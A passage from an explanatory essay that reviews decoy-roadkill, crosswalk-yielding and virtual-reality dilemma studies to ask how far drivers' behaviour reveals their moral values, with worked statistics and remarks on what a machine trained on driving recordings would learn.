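Across all the reptiles, 5.3 per cent of drivers hit one. Ashley and colleagues subtracted the 2.6 per cent who ran over the grease and concluded that 2.7 per cent had aimed at the reptile. Men hit a reptile in 50 of 803 passes, and women in 3 of 197. Another 33 drivers stopped to move the reptile off the road, and men and women did this about equally often.

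The evidence that drivers treated the animals differently from the grease is stronger for the snake than for the turtle. If drivers treated the turtle like the grease, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 22 against 13 about one time in six. A gap as large as the snake's would occur by chance about one time in a hundred.

The subtraction could also be wrong in either direction. If many drivers steer round a reptile, they will hit it by accident less often than they hit grease, and more than 2.7 per cent must have aimed. But a large object is easier to hit by accident than a small one. Hughes (2025), in *Road ecology of a Chihuahuan Desert snake community*, simulated snakes crossing a road 7.3 metres wide in front of cars with tyres 20 centimetres wide. With those dimensions, a passing car would run over a 10-centimetre-wide object placed at random across the road about 8 per cent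 of the time, and a metre-long snake stretched across the road about 33 per cent of the time. Cars that keep to their lanes hit objects on the centre line far less often than that, but they would still hit a long snake by accident more often than a short streak of grease.

A hose is a better control for a snake because it has the same shape. Three researchers at a Kansas community college used one in the late 1980s, and MeatEater reports that drivers hit a black rubber snake more often than a black hose.

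### Brazil and Australia

Researchers can also judge intent from the vehicle's path. In the peer-reviewed study *Intentional snake road-kill*, Secco, Ratton and colleagues (2014) laid metre-long cloth snakes and two-litre plastic bottles along a road in south-eastern Brazil and filmed them with hidden cameras. They called a hit deliberate only if the vehicle left its natural line and clearly moved towards the object. They judged 73 of the 141 hits deliberate, 42 on snakes and 31 on bottles.

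Secco and colleagues used the bottles to test whether drivers singled out snakes, and the difference was too small to rule out chance. They concluded that on long stretches of road some drivers will run over any small object. If so, a driver who deliberately hits a snake may have nothing against snakes in particular, though anyone who recognises a snake and crushes it anyway can't be giving its life much weight. The study lasted only four days, so it could have missed a moderate dislike of snakes. The cameras also took only one picture a second, which makes quick swerves hard to judge.

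Mesquita, Lipinski and Polidoro (2015), in *Less charismatic animals are more likely to be “road killed”*, found that Brazilian drivers distinguish between animals. Their peer-reviewed experiment used plastic spiders, snakes and chicks, with a real leaf as the control. Drivers see leaves all the time and have no reason to aim at or avoid them, so the researchers treated every hit on a leaf as an accident. Drivers hit spiders and snakes significantly more often than leaves, but there was no significant difference between how often they hit chicks and leaves. Drivers stopped only for chicks. The researchers also saw drivers frequently steer round the chicks, but didn't count how many did.

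*Do drivers intentionally target wildlife on roads?* (Beckmann and Shine, 2012), a peer-reviewed Australian study, compared what drivers said with what they did. A quarter of the people surveyed in the Northern Territory said they ran over cane toads, an invasive species, on purpose. The researchers then put model toads, frogs and snakes on a rural highway, along with control objects, and inferred intent from the hit rate. Drivers hit the toads no more often than chance would predict, and no more often than any other model.

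The survey answers may still have been honest. Someone who aims at one toad in ten could truthfully say yes, and if a quarter of drivers did that, they would add only 2.5 hits for every hundred passes. The observations also took place after dark, so some drivers who would have aimed at a toad may not have recognised it.

### Three informal experiments

The best-known figures come from experiments that were not peer reviewed. Nathan Weaver, a student at Clemson University in South Carolina, put a rubber turtle in the middle of a lane, where a car going straight could straddle it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Turtles' tough crossing* reports that 267 vehicles passed in an hour and that seven swerved and ran over it. Several others seemed to try to hit it but missed. On another road a week later, one car in 50 hit it.

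Weaver judged intent by watching for a swerve, and the newspaper mentions no control object. Seven in 267 is 2.6 per cent, the same rate at which Ontario drivers accidentally ran over the grease. The roads and positions differ, so this doesn't show that Weaver's drivers hit the turtle by accident. But his result depends entirely on whether he read their steering correctly.

Mark Rober, a NASA engineer, put a rubber turtle, snake and tarantula on the shoulder of a road, where drivers have little reason to go. Live Science reports that 6 per cent of 1,000 passing drivers swerved to hit an animal. None hit a leaf that Rober used as a control, so accidents at that spot must have been rare. Faunalytics' *Intentional Vehicle-Wildlife Collisions* breaks the total down into 3.2 per cent for the tarantula, 1.8 for the snake and 1.0 for the turtle. These add up to 6, so each is a share of all 1,000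 drivers. If a quarter of the drivers met each object, about 13 per cent of those who met the tarantula hit it, and 4 per cent of those who met the turtle did.

*Driver bias in intentional wildlife-vehicle collisions*, a conference abstract by Wilkinson and Derting at Murray State University in Kentucky, compared how often drivers hit a model snake, a model turtle and a red cup. The cup showed how often drivers hit an object that wasn't an animal. Wilkinson and Derting watched 50 vehicles per trial. Drivers hit the snake significantly more often than the turtle or the cup, but didn't hit the turtle significantly more often than the cup. Vehicle type made no difference in this abstract, but in another version, *Driver Bias in Intentional Wildlife-Vehicle Collisions*, car drivers hit the models less often than van and truck drivers.

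### What drivers say they do

Faunalytics' *Highway-related Wildlife Mortality Study* summarises a survey in which 96 per cent of drivers said they took extra care where wildlife might be present, and most of those said they slowed down. Concern was lower for snakes (55 per cent) than for turtles (87 per cent), which fits the decoy results.

In the same survey, 74 per cent said they had stopped to help a harmed animal. That sounds impossible to square with Ontario, where 3.3 per cent stopped, but the survey asked about a whole driving life and the experiment recorded a single encounter. If every driver had a 3.3 per cent chance of stopping each time, the share who had stopped at least once after 40 encounters would be

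$$1 - 0.967^{40} \approx 0.74.$$

Both figures could therefore be accurate. A machine trained on recordings would see the rare stops, while the drivers remember having helped.

Wolfe, Fleming and Bateman (2019), in *Surveying Attitudes toward Reptiles on Roads*, asked Western Australian drivers how likely they would be to rescue various animals, and the answers averaged about 7 out of 10. When the researchers put rubber lizards and snakes at the edge of a road in Perth, one driver in 900 tried to rescue one, and they saw no driver hit one deliberately. People who answer an online survey about animals probably like animals more than the average driver does, but that can hardly explain the whole gap.

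The clearest Australian evidence that drivers know the precautions and don't take them comes from a national park near Sydney. In *Contradiction and Complacency Shape Attitudes towards the Toll of Roads on Wildlife*, Ramp, Wilson and Croft (2016) surveyed 156 residents and visitors, and 83 per cent said they slowed down where there were animals. But sensors on the park's roads recorded average speeds above the limit for most of the day. Traffic tended to be fastest in the early morning and to speed up again in the evening, when animals are most likely to be on the road. Drivers who had been in more collisions were less likely to call roadkill a very serious problem.

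Ramp and colleagues suggest that drivers become complacent because hitting a small animal rarely hurts anyone in the car, and that they put getting to work on time first. The sensors measured all traffic, so the people who answered the questionnaire may have been slower than average. Even if they weren't, speeding is weak evidence that they didn't care. A survey of the park's main route found 112 carcasses in 143 days, and about 3,000 vehicles a day used the main road out of the park, which makes roughly one carcass for every 3,800 trips. Suppose slowing down costs a driver 20 seconds and removes the risk completely. It would be worthwhile only for someone willing to give up

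$$20 \times 3{,}800 = 76{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

or about 21 hours, for one animal. If the survey missed nine carcasses in ten, the figure would still be about two hours. A driver who would gladly spend ten minutes rescuing a wallaby could speed through the park every morning without contradiction.

### Why a driver may not brake or swerve

At night, many drivers see the animal too late. Leurs and Kirkpatrick (2024) point out in *Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions in Tasmania* that most Tasmanian animals are active between dusk and dawn, when drivers see less and pay less attention. If the headlights reveal an animal 45 metres away, the same distance as the turtle in the earlier example, a driver with the same slow reaction can stop in time only from about 53 kilometres an hour or less. At 90 kilometres an hour, the limit on some rural roads in Tasmania, the car reaches the animal before the driver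 touches the brake. Most of the decoy experiments avoided this problem by testing drivers in daylight, so their results don't carry over to the hours when many animals die.

Of the drivers Ramp and colleagues questioned, 45 per cent said they would consider an animal's size when deciding whether to avoid it. A deer is easier to see than a turtle, and hitting one can kill the driver. A driver who cared only about the car would also brake for a deer, so braking for one is poor evidence of concern for deer. Braking for a turtle is much better evidence of concern for the animal, provided the driver has seen it.

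Drivers may also be following safety advice. MeatEater reports that police departments and insurers in the United States tell drivers to brake and keep going straight, and never to swerve for an animal, because a car that swerves at speed can spin, hit a tree or run into other traffic. Ramp and colleagues give the same warning for Australia. Many drivers swerve anyway. Of Ramp and colleagues' respondents, 78 per cent said they braked to avoid an animal and 49 per cent said they swerved. In a 2023 insurer's survey cited by Leurs and Kirkpatrick, 61 per cent of Australian drivers said they would swerve or brake suddenly. A driver who keeps going straight and hits the animal may care about it as much as one who swerves, but know the advice better. An observer could use the brake lights to help tell this driver from one who didn't react at all.

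Finally, a driver may be afraid of being hit from behind. The Ontario team removed this reason by counting only vehicles travelling alone, which excluded about a third of the 3,015 that passed. This makes the remaining drivers' behaviour easier to interpret, but the results describe people who could stop safely, and many drivers in ordinary traffic can't.

### The ducklings on Highway 30

On 27 June 2010, Emma Czornobaj stopped her car in the left lane of Highway 30, south of Montreal, to help some ducklings. A motorcycle hit the back of the car at speed, killing André Roy and his teenage daughter Jessie, who was riding with him. CTV News's *Guilty on all counts for woman who parked for ducks* reports that in 2014 a jury convicted Czornobaj on all four counts of criminal negligence causing death and dangerous driving causing death. Her sentence was 90 days in jail, 240 hours of community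 service and a ten-year driving ban. Canada Moto Guide's *“Duck driver” who caused fatal Quebec crash loses appeal* (2017) reports that Quebec's Court of Appeal upheld the sentence.

It is far more likely that Czornobaj didn't think about what might come up behind her than that she valued a few ducklings above two human lives. An analyst who assumed that she knew the risks would draw the second conclusion from the recording. According to Global News, she testified, "I know it was a mistake." In terms of the turtle inequality, she acted as if $c$, the cost of stopping, were small, when it was enormous. A machine that learned her weighting correctly but estimated the danger better would still give weight to the ducklings' safety, but it would not have parked there.

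Most people would praise a driver who stopped for ducklings on an empty country lane. A machine that learned only "stop for birds" from such drivers would be dangerous on a motorway. Training only on motorway driving could instead produce a machine that never stops for birds.

### The drivers who pass by

The decoy experiments give a rough estimate of how many drivers go out of their way to kill or save a small animal, at least by day and with nobody close behind. Usually a few drivers in a hundred aim for the animal, more of them for snakes and spiders than for turtles, though the Perth study found none. In Ontario, about three in a hundred stopped to help. MeatEater reports that 17 of the 33 rescuers there stopped for the snake, so drivers rescued snakes about as often as turtles even though they hit snakes more often.

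The other 914 of the 1,000 drivers who encountered a reptile decoy in Ontario drove past without touching it. Some may have seen it and given it extra room, and others may never have noticed it, but the observers recorded both as a miss. Because the decoys lay on the centre line, these drivers didn't have to lose any time to spare the animal. The researchers put the decoys there because one in the path of the wheels could have caused a crash, but this meant the experiment didn't test whether ordinary drivers would slow down for a turtle they were about to hit.

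Even when drivers react to an animal, their motive is unclear. In the Perth study, Wolfe and colleagues found that 12 per cent of drivers slowed or shifted position on an empty road, compared with 26 per cent for a coffee cup and 30 per cent for a rubber lizard. Many of those who reacted to the lizard would therefore probably have done the same for litter. Some drivers were visibly looking at a phone or in the mirror. Unlike attentive drivers, they reacted no more to the models than to an empty road, so their failure to react is evidence of where they were looking rather than how much they care.

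Even for a driver who recognised the turtle, the turtle inequality gives only an upper limit on how much the driver valued its life. If stopping to move the turtle was safe and would take two minutes, and the turtle otherwise had a 30 per cent chance of being killed, a driver who knew this and drove on valued its life at less than $120 / 0.3 = 400$ seconds. That driver might care nothing for the turtle, or might be willing to give up six minutes to save it.

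## How drivers treat pedestrians at crossings

Few drivers in daylight would mistake a person at a zebra crossing for anything else, whereas a driver who passes a turtle may have taken it for a stone. Researchers study crossings without traffic lights, where drivers have to decide whether to stop. They usually have someone stand at the kerb and look towards the oncoming traffic, then count how many drivers yield by slowing or stopping to let the person cross.

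In most of these experiments, the person at the kerb is in no danger. Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2014), in *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, note that they tested courtesy rather than obedience to the law, because drivers in Oregon have to stop only once a pedestrian has stepped into the crossing. Their pedestrians stayed on the kerb until a car had clearly yielded. A driver who carried on delayed them by a few seconds, so the results are better evidence of how drivers value a stranger's time than of how they value a stranger's life.

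### How often drivers stop

In most American studies, fewer than half of drivers stop. Coughenour, Abelar and colleagues (2020), in *Estimated Car Cost as a Predictor of Driver Yielding Behaviors for Pedestrians*, had four people cross at two places in Las Vegas, and 28 per cent of 461 cars yielded. In Milwaukee in 2016, observers watched ordinary pedestrians at 20 crossings and left out drivers who were too close to stop safely. Of the other 364 drivers, 60 (16 per cent) yielded, and the rate at individual crossings ranged from 0 to 60 per cent. The Federal Highway Administration's *Crosswalk Marking Selection Guide* (2023) cites an average yielding rate of 33 per cent, with a range from 0 to 95 per cent, across 58 American crossings that had painted markings but no other safety measures.

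Drivers' regard for pedestrians can hardly vary as much from one street to the next as their yielding does. *Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (Kahn, McMahon and colleagues, 2017) gives more direct evidence from an experiment on a single street in Portland, Oregon. In September 2015, the crossing had no markings. Every intersection in Oregon is legally a crosswalk, but the first car stopped in only 9 of 319 trials, and in four trials out of five no car stopped. The city then painted zebra stripes and a stop line, and put up signs. In June 2016, the first car stopped in 55 per cent of trials, and some car stopped in 97 per cent.

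The researchers used different pedestrians the second time and had no comparison street, but neither could explain a jump from 3 to 55 per cent. The stripes and signs probably made drivers expect people to cross there and see stopping as a duty, since drivers can't have come to care almost twenty times as much about pedestrians in nine months.

In Japan, a whole country changed. Yoshimura (2026), in *千葉県船橋市におけるRRFBの実証実験の報告*, a presentation on a trial of flashing lights at crossings, gives the national share of drivers who stopped for a waiting pedestrian:

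| Year | Drivers who stopped | Police citations for obstructing pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 7.6% | 111,142 |
| 2019 | 17.1% | 229,395 |
| 2022 | 39.8% | 336,504 |
| 2025 | 56.7% | 301,152 |

Fear of a fine probably explains part of the rise. But between 2022 and 2025 the police issued fewer citations while the share of drivers who stopped kept growing, which is consistent with stopping becoming normal. A machine trained on Japanese driving from 2016 would stop for pedestrians far less often than one trained on driving from 2025, although many of the drivers would be the same people.

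Habits also differ within Japan. Japan Today's *Survey finds only 23% of vehicles stop for pedestrians at crosswalks* reports that 72.4 per cent of drivers stopped in Nagano prefecture in 2020, against a national average of just over 20 per cent. A year later the figure in Okayama was 10.3 per cent, according to SoraNews24's *Okayama ninja video credited with drastically improving traffic manners* (2023). The survey covers only two crossings and about 200 vehicles in each prefecture, so the choice of site affects the results, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In South Korea, Jo reports in Asia Economy that a government survey found only 4.3 per cent of drivers yielding at crossings without signals.

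### Faster drivers yield less

The transport news site Streetsblog USA reported that at basic crossings, marked with two parallel white lines, about three in four American drivers yielded to pedestrians when travelling at 20 miles per hour, but only one in eight did at 30. At crossings with bolder stripes, one in four yielded at 30.

The original research is in the Federal Highway Administration's guide. Kittelson, the engineering firm that ran it, describes the method in *Why Crosswalk Design Matters*. Researchers staged 1,200 attempts to cross at 32 sites in California, Florida, North Carolina and Oregon, all on two-lane roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. The pedestrians were white men of similar height and build, in similar clothes. Each walked up to the crossing, made eye contact with the driver and waited, while a camera and speed gun recorded the traffic. Overall,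 40 per cent of drivers yielded at the basic crossings and 54 per cent at the bolder ones.

The guide's text doesn't give the 75 per cent or the one in eight. They seem to be readings from a curve that the researchers fitted to their data, and they agree well with its other findings. On a curve of this kind, called logistic, each extra mile per hour divides the odds of yielding by the same factor. The odds are 3 to 1 at 20 miles per hour and 1 to 7 at 30, so they fall by a factor of 21 over ten miles per hour. Halfway between, they are

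$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{21}} \approx 0.65,$$

which means that about 40 per cent of drivers would yield at 25 miles per hour, the same as the average for the basic crossings. At 40 the curve gives less than 1 per cent, and the guide says that drivers at that speed can essentially be expected not to yield.

Other researchers have also found that drivers yield less often at higher speeds, but the drop is not always as steep. Streetsblog SF's *Drivers Much More Likely to Yield to Pedestrians on 20 MPH Streets* (2015) describes a study of nine crossings in Boston, with 100 attempts to cross at each. Drivers were nearly four times as likely to yield at around 20 miles per hour as at 40, whereas the curve from the four states implies a ratio of about a hundred. In Minnesota, researchers recorded 3,314 encounters at 18 intersections. InTransition's *Speed Signage Impact Yielding to Pedestrians* reports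 that vehicles in that study travelling at 25 miles per hour or more were significantly less likely to yield. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) later used the Minnesota data in *Large Language Models for Pedestrian Safety* to test how well language models predict yielding.

### Why speed matters

A faster car needs more room to stop. If a driver takes $t$ seconds to react and then brakes at a steady rate $a$ from speed $v$, the stopping distance is

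$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and moderate braking of 3.4 metres per second squared, this gives:

| Speed | Distance while reacting | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph (8.9 m/s) | 13.4 m | 11.8 m | 25.2 m |
| 30 mph (13.4 m/s) | 20.1 m | 26.5 m | 46.6 m |

A driver who notices a pedestrian 35 metres before the crossing can stop comfortably from 20 miles per hour but not from 30. Stopping distance probably explains only part of the fall in yielding at higher speeds. Kittelson's pedestrians approached the crossing while the car was still what the firm calls an appropriate distance away. The Milwaukee observers allowed even more room. On a street with a 30-mile-per-hour limit, they excluded any driver within 60 metres, and 84 per cent of the remaining drivers still didn't yield. Some of those drivers may have been speeding and unable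 to stop, but surely not most.

Stopping from a higher speed also takes more time and is less comfortable. If a driver brakes as above and then speeds up again at 2 metres per second squared, the stop delays the driver by about 3.6 seconds at 20 miles per hour and 5.3 seconds at 30, plus the time the pedestrian takes to cross. Lost time alone could explain the fall from 75 per cent to one in eight only if more than six in ten drivers would accept the shorter delay but not the longer one. Drivers are unlikely to agree that closely about how much two seconds matter. Some may also worry more about the car behind when they brake from 30.

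Drivers may also expect the pedestrian to wait, and they are usually right. InTransition reports that only 4 per cent of the Minnesota pedestrians started to cross before a large enough gap appeared in the traffic, and more than 35 per cent kept waiting after one did. In Milwaukee, drivers yielded more often to people who stood in the street or clearly showed they meant to cross.

Driving on can be the considerate choice if the pedestrian will wait. A car 47 metres away at 30 miles per hour passes the crossing in 3.5 seconds, so stopping saves the pedestrian at most 3.5 seconds and delays the driver by more than 5. A driver who valued the pedestrian's time as much as their own would carry on if no other cars were coming. If a long line of cars followed, stopping would save the pedestrian more time but would also delay every driver in the line.

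Streetsblog USA cites survival rates of about 90 per cent for pedestrians hit at 20 miles per hour and 40 per cent at 30. Estimates vary, but the danger clearly rises with speed, so a driver who was afraid of hitting a pedestrian would have more reason to slow down at 30 than at 20. Yet faster drivers yield less, which suggests that most of them don't expect a collision.

The researchers didn't choose how fast anyone drove. Impatient people may both drive faster and refuse to stop, and streets with faster traffic may have fewer pedestrians. Drivers who have already decided to stop may also slow down early, so their low measured speed is partly a result of that decision. Following the same drivers on the same street before and after a cut in the speed limit would remove some of the differences between drivers and between streets.

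### Race, gender and the price of the car

Goddard and colleagues sent three Black and three white men, all in their twenties and identically dressed, to a marked crossing in downtown Portland in autumn 2013. Over 88 trials, an average of 2.02 cars passed the Black men before one stopped, compared with 0.98 for the white men. The Black men waited 32 per cent longer on average, 9.79 seconds compared with 7.40.

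The first driver to arrive stopped in 49 per cent of the trials with a Black man and 56 per cent of those with a white man, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the gap between the two groups arose with the drivers who followed. At least two cars passed in 45 per cent of the trials with a Black man and 22 per cent of those with a white man. Goddard and colleagues suggest that some drivers copied the car in front.

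The longer wait didn't recur in the 2016 trials at the newly painted crossing, where Kahn and colleagues found no difference by race in waiting time and no overall difference in the number of cars that passed. But the first car stopped more often for white pedestrians than for Black ones, and more often for women than for men. Coughenour and colleagues found differences in the same directions in Las Vegas.

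| Experiment | Pedestrians | Yielded to white pedestrians | Yielded to Black pedestrians | Yielded to women | Yielded to men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland, 2013 (first cars) | 6 | 56% | 49% | None took part | 52% |
| Portland, 2016 (first cars) | 10 | 59% | 49% | 61% | 51% |
| Las Vegas, published 2020 (all cars) | 4 | 31% | 25% | 31% | 24% |

The three experiments together show a racial gap of about 8 percentage points. Chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in a hundred if every car were separate evidence, but only 20 pedestrians took part, and one person's posture or expression can affect every driver who meets them. The six men in the 2013 experiment can be divided into two labelled groups of three in 20 ways, so even the most extreme result, with all three Black men waiting longer than all three white men, would occur by chance one time in twenty. In the 2016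 trials, two of the three Black women dropped out, so every result for Black women comes from one person.

The Milwaukee observers also found that drivers yielded more often to white pedestrians. The odds of yielding were about 2.7 times as high, after adjusting for traffic, speed limits and other site features. But white pedestrians were concentrated at a few crossings, and drivers there may have stopped more for everybody. Drivers in Milwaukee didn't treat men and women significantly differently.

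An earlier Las Vegas experiment, *Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes* (2017), included the more dangerous case of a pedestrian already in the road. At a crossing in a high-income neighbourhood, more cars drove through in front of a Black woman than in front of a white woman. Denning, in *The Role of Race—and Brain Science—in Pedestrian Fatalities*, notes no significant racial difference at a second crossing, in a low-income neighbourhood. Since only one woman of each race took part, the experiment can't separate the effect of race from other differences between the two women.

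Coughenour and colleagues also estimated the value of each car, and found that the odds of yielding fell by 3 per cent for every extra $1,000. At that rate, if 28 per cent of drivers yield in cars of one value, about 22 per cent would yield in cars worth $10,000 more. In 2012 the psychologist Paul Piff and colleagues reported that drivers of expensive-looking cars yielded less, and argued more broadly that people of higher social class behave less ethically. *Social status and unethical behavior* describes two larger, preregistered repeats of Piff's field studies, which found no such pattern. The effect of car value is therefore much less certain than the effect of speed.

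### What the racial gap could mean

Drivers who yield less often to Black pedestrians may give those pedestrians' time less weight, act on an unconscious bias they would reject if they knew of it, or notice Black pedestrians later. A machine trained to predict what drivers do could learn this difference in yielding in any of these cases, but the first is the only one in which it would be copying something the drivers might endorse.

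Kimberly Kahn, the psychologist who led the second Portland study, favours unconscious bias as the explanation. In a summary from the Transportation Research and Education Center, she says such biases are more likely to affect people who have to make quick decisions with a lot going on around them, as drivers do. Her team found that the race and gender of the drivers who stopped were unrelated to whom they stopped for, which fits a bias that people absorb from the culture around them. But observers recorded only 34 of those drivers as non-white, so a difference between white and non-white drivers would have been hard to detect. Goddard and colleagues, including Kahn, say their own experiment can't establish the source of the bias.

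Visibility affects yielding. The IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, reports that lighting up poorly lit crossings in Kalamazoo, Michigan, tripled the odds that drivers would yield. Better lighting doesn't make drivers more considerate, so many of those who had failed to yield must not have seen the pedestrian in time. The Portland and Las Vegas experiments didn't measure whether drivers also noticed pedestrians of one race sooner than those of another.

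In Portland in 2016, drivers who stopped for white pedestrians stayed behind the stop line slightly more than half the time, but those who stopped for Black pedestrians did so less than a third of the time. Inattention could still explain this difference. All these drivers saw the pedestrian, but a driver who notices someone late stops further forward. Video showing when each car began to slow would help test this explanation. If drivers brake later for Black pedestrians, they may be noticing them later or hesitating about whether to stop. If they brake at the same moment but stop closer, inattention is a poor explanation.

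Kahn and colleagues also interviewed twelve Black residents of Portland in groups. One described waiting at an intersection while cars went by, until a white person stepped up on the other side and a car stopped. Experiences like this are a reason to take the gap seriously, but they can't show what causes it, since two people waiting are also easier to notice than one.

Driving simulators could separate the explanations better, and Goddard and colleagues recommend them. Researchers could show drivers figures that move identically and differ only in skin colour, and track where the drivers look. If the gap disappears when drivers look at both figures for equally long, attention probably explains it. If it remains, the researchers could give drivers more time to decide, which should reduce an unconscious bias but not a deliberate preference.

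Asking drivers whether they care less about Black pedestrians would reveal little, because few would admit it. Researchers could instead show drivers their own results and then observe how they drive, preferably without their knowledge. Drivers who start treating everyone equally were probably acting against their own values before.

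## Simulated road dilemmas: telling a moral weighting from an error

In a simulator, researchers control what a driver sees and how long the driver has to act, which they seldom know exactly on a real road. They can show every driver the same obstacles, give some drivers more time than others, and include trials in which one option is plainly worse. Drivers who pick the worse option in those trials have probably made a mistake, and the rate of such mistakes helps researchers interpret the harder choices. Simulators also allow collisions that nobody could stage on a street.

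*Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers, including an experiment that shows why it matters to include trials with a harmless way out. Drivers had two seconds, in poor visibility, to avoid five pedestrians. In one group, the way round led into a single pedestrian, and 43 per cent of drivers avoided the five. In the other group, the way round was empty, and 62.5 per cent avoided them. Since more than a third of drivers hit the five even when they could have avoided hitting anyone, the first group's result doesn't show that most drivers would rather kill five people than one. Eye tracking showed that drivers glanced left and right less often in the critical moments, so many may never have seen the way out. Only 32 people took part, so the percentages are rough.

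### Seventeen obstacles and two lanes

Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, tried to work out the values behind such choices. Their 105 participants, mostly students and visitors to a philosophy conference, wore a headset that put them in the driver's seat of a car on a suburban road. Two obstacles appeared out of a wall of fog, one in each lane. The car had no brake, but participants could switch lanes with the arrow keys until about 15 metres before impact. The car then hit the obstacle in its lane. A rising tone indicated how much time remained. The researchers varied the car's speed and the distance of the fog to give participants 4 seconds to choose in one set of trials and 1 second in another.

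The 17 obstacles included objects, animals, single people, and groups of people and animals. An empty lane was an eighteenth option, so there were 153 possible pairs. Each participant saw nine pairs at each speed.

The researchers left out one person who had misunderstood the task, and three whose choices were the opposite of the model's predictions more than half the time. Those three may have been confused or joking, or they may have had unusual values, but their key presses would look the same in each case.

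The main model gives each obstacle a single number, $v$. Leaving aside any preference for a particular lane, the probability that a participant spares obstacle A and hits obstacle B is

$$P(\text{spare A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_A - v_B)}}.$$

The difference $v_A - v_B$ is the log-odds of sparing A, meaning the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of sparing A and the chance of hitting it. In the slow trials, the boy had a value of 2.76 and the man 2.12. The difference is 0.64, so the model predicts that participants would spare the boy 65.5 per cent of the time.

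Sütfeld and colleagues call these numbers values of life, but the numbers measure how consistently people chose, not how much they cared. The 65.5 per cent could mean that everyone slightly favours the boy and sometimes picks the man, or that about two-thirds of people would always save the boy and the rest would always save the man. The researchers pooled everyone's choices, and each person typically met each obstacle only once at each speed, so we can't tell from the data which is true.

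On trials the researchers had not used to fit it, the model correctly predicted 91.6 per cent of choices in the slow trials and 80.8 per cent in the fast ones. A more flexible model, with a separate number for every pair of obstacles, did slightly worse, at 89.3 and 78.8 per cent. In the slow trials, that model ranked the goat above the boar, the boar above the deer, and the deer above the goat. This cycle would fail the extended version of Samuelson's consistency test, but with only about six trials for each pair, chance could easily have produced it.

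A much cruder model, with one value for all animals, one for all single people and so on, predicted 91.2 per cent of the slow choices. Nearly all of the more detailed model's success therefore came from broad categories. Participants hit objects to spare animals, and animals to spare people. The experiment provides much less evidence about how they ranked one person against another, or a dog against a goat.

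### How errors shrink the fitted values

When one lane was empty, participants still hit the only obstacle in 2.8 per cent of slow trials and 12.0 per cent of fast trials. Sütfeld and colleagues treat these collisions as slips, since hardly anyone would hit the obstacle on purpose. The spread of the fitted values also halved under time pressure. Taken at face value, this would mean that people in a hurry see only half as much difference in value between a child and a dog.

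But errors alone can shrink a fitted value. Someone who presses keys at random will hit the only obstacle half the time, so an error rate of 2.8 per cent implies random responses in 5.6 per cent of trials, and 12.0 per cent implies 24 per cent. Suppose a driver truly prefers one option 95 per cent of the time. The researchers would then see the driver choose it this often:

$$\text{slow: } 0.944 \times 0.95 + 0.056 \times 0.5 \approx 0.925$$

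$$\text{fast: } 0.76 \times 0.95 + 0.24 \times 0.5 = 0.842$$

The log-odds are about 2.5 in the slow trials and 1.7 in the fast ones, so the fitted difference shrinks by a third although the driver's values haven't changed. The result is the same if drivers always know what they want but press the wrong key in 2.8 or 12.0 per cent of trials.

The size of the effect depends on how strong the preference is:

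| How often the driver truly prefers the option | Log-odds, slow trials | Log-odds, fast trials | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.38 | 0.31 | 20% |
| 80% | 1.28 | 0.98 | 23% |
| 95% | 2.51 | 1.67 | 33% |
| 99% | 3.25 | 1.92 | 41% |
| 100% | 3.55 | 1.99 | 44% |

Errors compress strong preferences more than weak ones, which fits the finding that in the fast trials the two ends of the scale, the empty lane and the groups, were no longer clearly separated from their neighbours. But at the measured error rates, even a driver who never wavers would show a shrinkage of only 44 per cent, so errors account for only part of the halving.

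The fall in prediction accuracy provides a second check. If participants slipped in 2.8 per cent of the slow trials, a model that predicted 91.6 per cent of their actual choices would have predicted about 94.1 per cent of their intended ones. If they slipped in 12.0 per cent of trials, the same model would be right 83.5 per cent of the time. Its actual accuracy was 80.8 per cent, so slips explain about three-quarters of the drop.

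The unexplained part of the fall in accuracy may be smaller than it looks. Each condition had only about a hundred trials with an empty lane, so the error rates are based on roughly 3 collisions in one condition and 12 in the other. A true error rate of 15 per cent in the fast trials would explain the whole fall. People can also recognise an empty lane faster than they can tell a man from a woman, so they probably made more mistakes when both lanes were occupied.

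Alternatively, one second may be too short for people to finish weighing the options, so they act on a vaguer preference than they would with more time. Sütfeld and colleagues say that their data can't show whether this happened or errors explain everything. The fitted values don't distinguish the two explanations either, because halving every value gives the same predictions as keeping the values and halving the rationality parameter, the number that sets how reliably people pick the option they value more. Asking participants after each fast trial which obstacle they had meant to hit would help, because people usually know when they have pressed the wrong key.

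Time pressure can also change choices in a way that random errors can't. In another experiment that Pucci and Gagliardi describe, 60 people on a virtual mountain road had either 5 or 30 seconds to choose between hitting a pedestrian and sacrificing themselves. Most choices were self-sacrifice, and the shorter limit made it more common, whereas random key presses would have pulled the rate towards a half. Perhaps steering away from a person is partly a reflex, which the people with 30 seconds had time to overrule.

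### Staying in the lane

Omission bias is a tendency to prefer harm from inaction to harm from action. In the slow trials, participants tended to stay in their starting lane. The fitted effect of 0.47 implies that they stayed about 62 per cent of the time when the two obstacles had equal values. The bias was far too weak to matter when one lane held a person and the other an animal.

It also disappeared in the fast trials. People changed lanes more often under time pressure, an average of 1.04 times per trial compared with 0.82 in the slower trials. If they had just run out of time, they would have stayed in their lane more often. Their mistakes included both swerving into the more valuable obstacle and failing to swerve away from it.

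The bias towards staying in the lane in the slow trials could reflect a moral view that steering into a person is worse than failing to steer away from one. It could also be inertia, because a participant who doesn't care which of two obstacles the car hits has no reason to press a key, much as employees with no strong view about a savings plan keep the default. Trials in which both obstacles are objects could help to tell these explanations apart. Hitting an object wrongs nobody, so if participants stay in their lane just as often in those trials, the cause is probably inertia.

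*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* criticises psychologists for habitually assuming an answer to this question. They label "do something" responses utilitarian (aimed at minimising total harm) and "do nothing" responses deontological (following a duty, such as the duty not to kill), so they would count a participant who froze as deontological.

On a real road, drivers also stay in their lane because swerving is dangerous. A machine trained on their driving would learn to do the same, but recordings alone wouldn't show how much of that habit comes from caution and how much from a view about causing harm.

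### The same dilemmas in text

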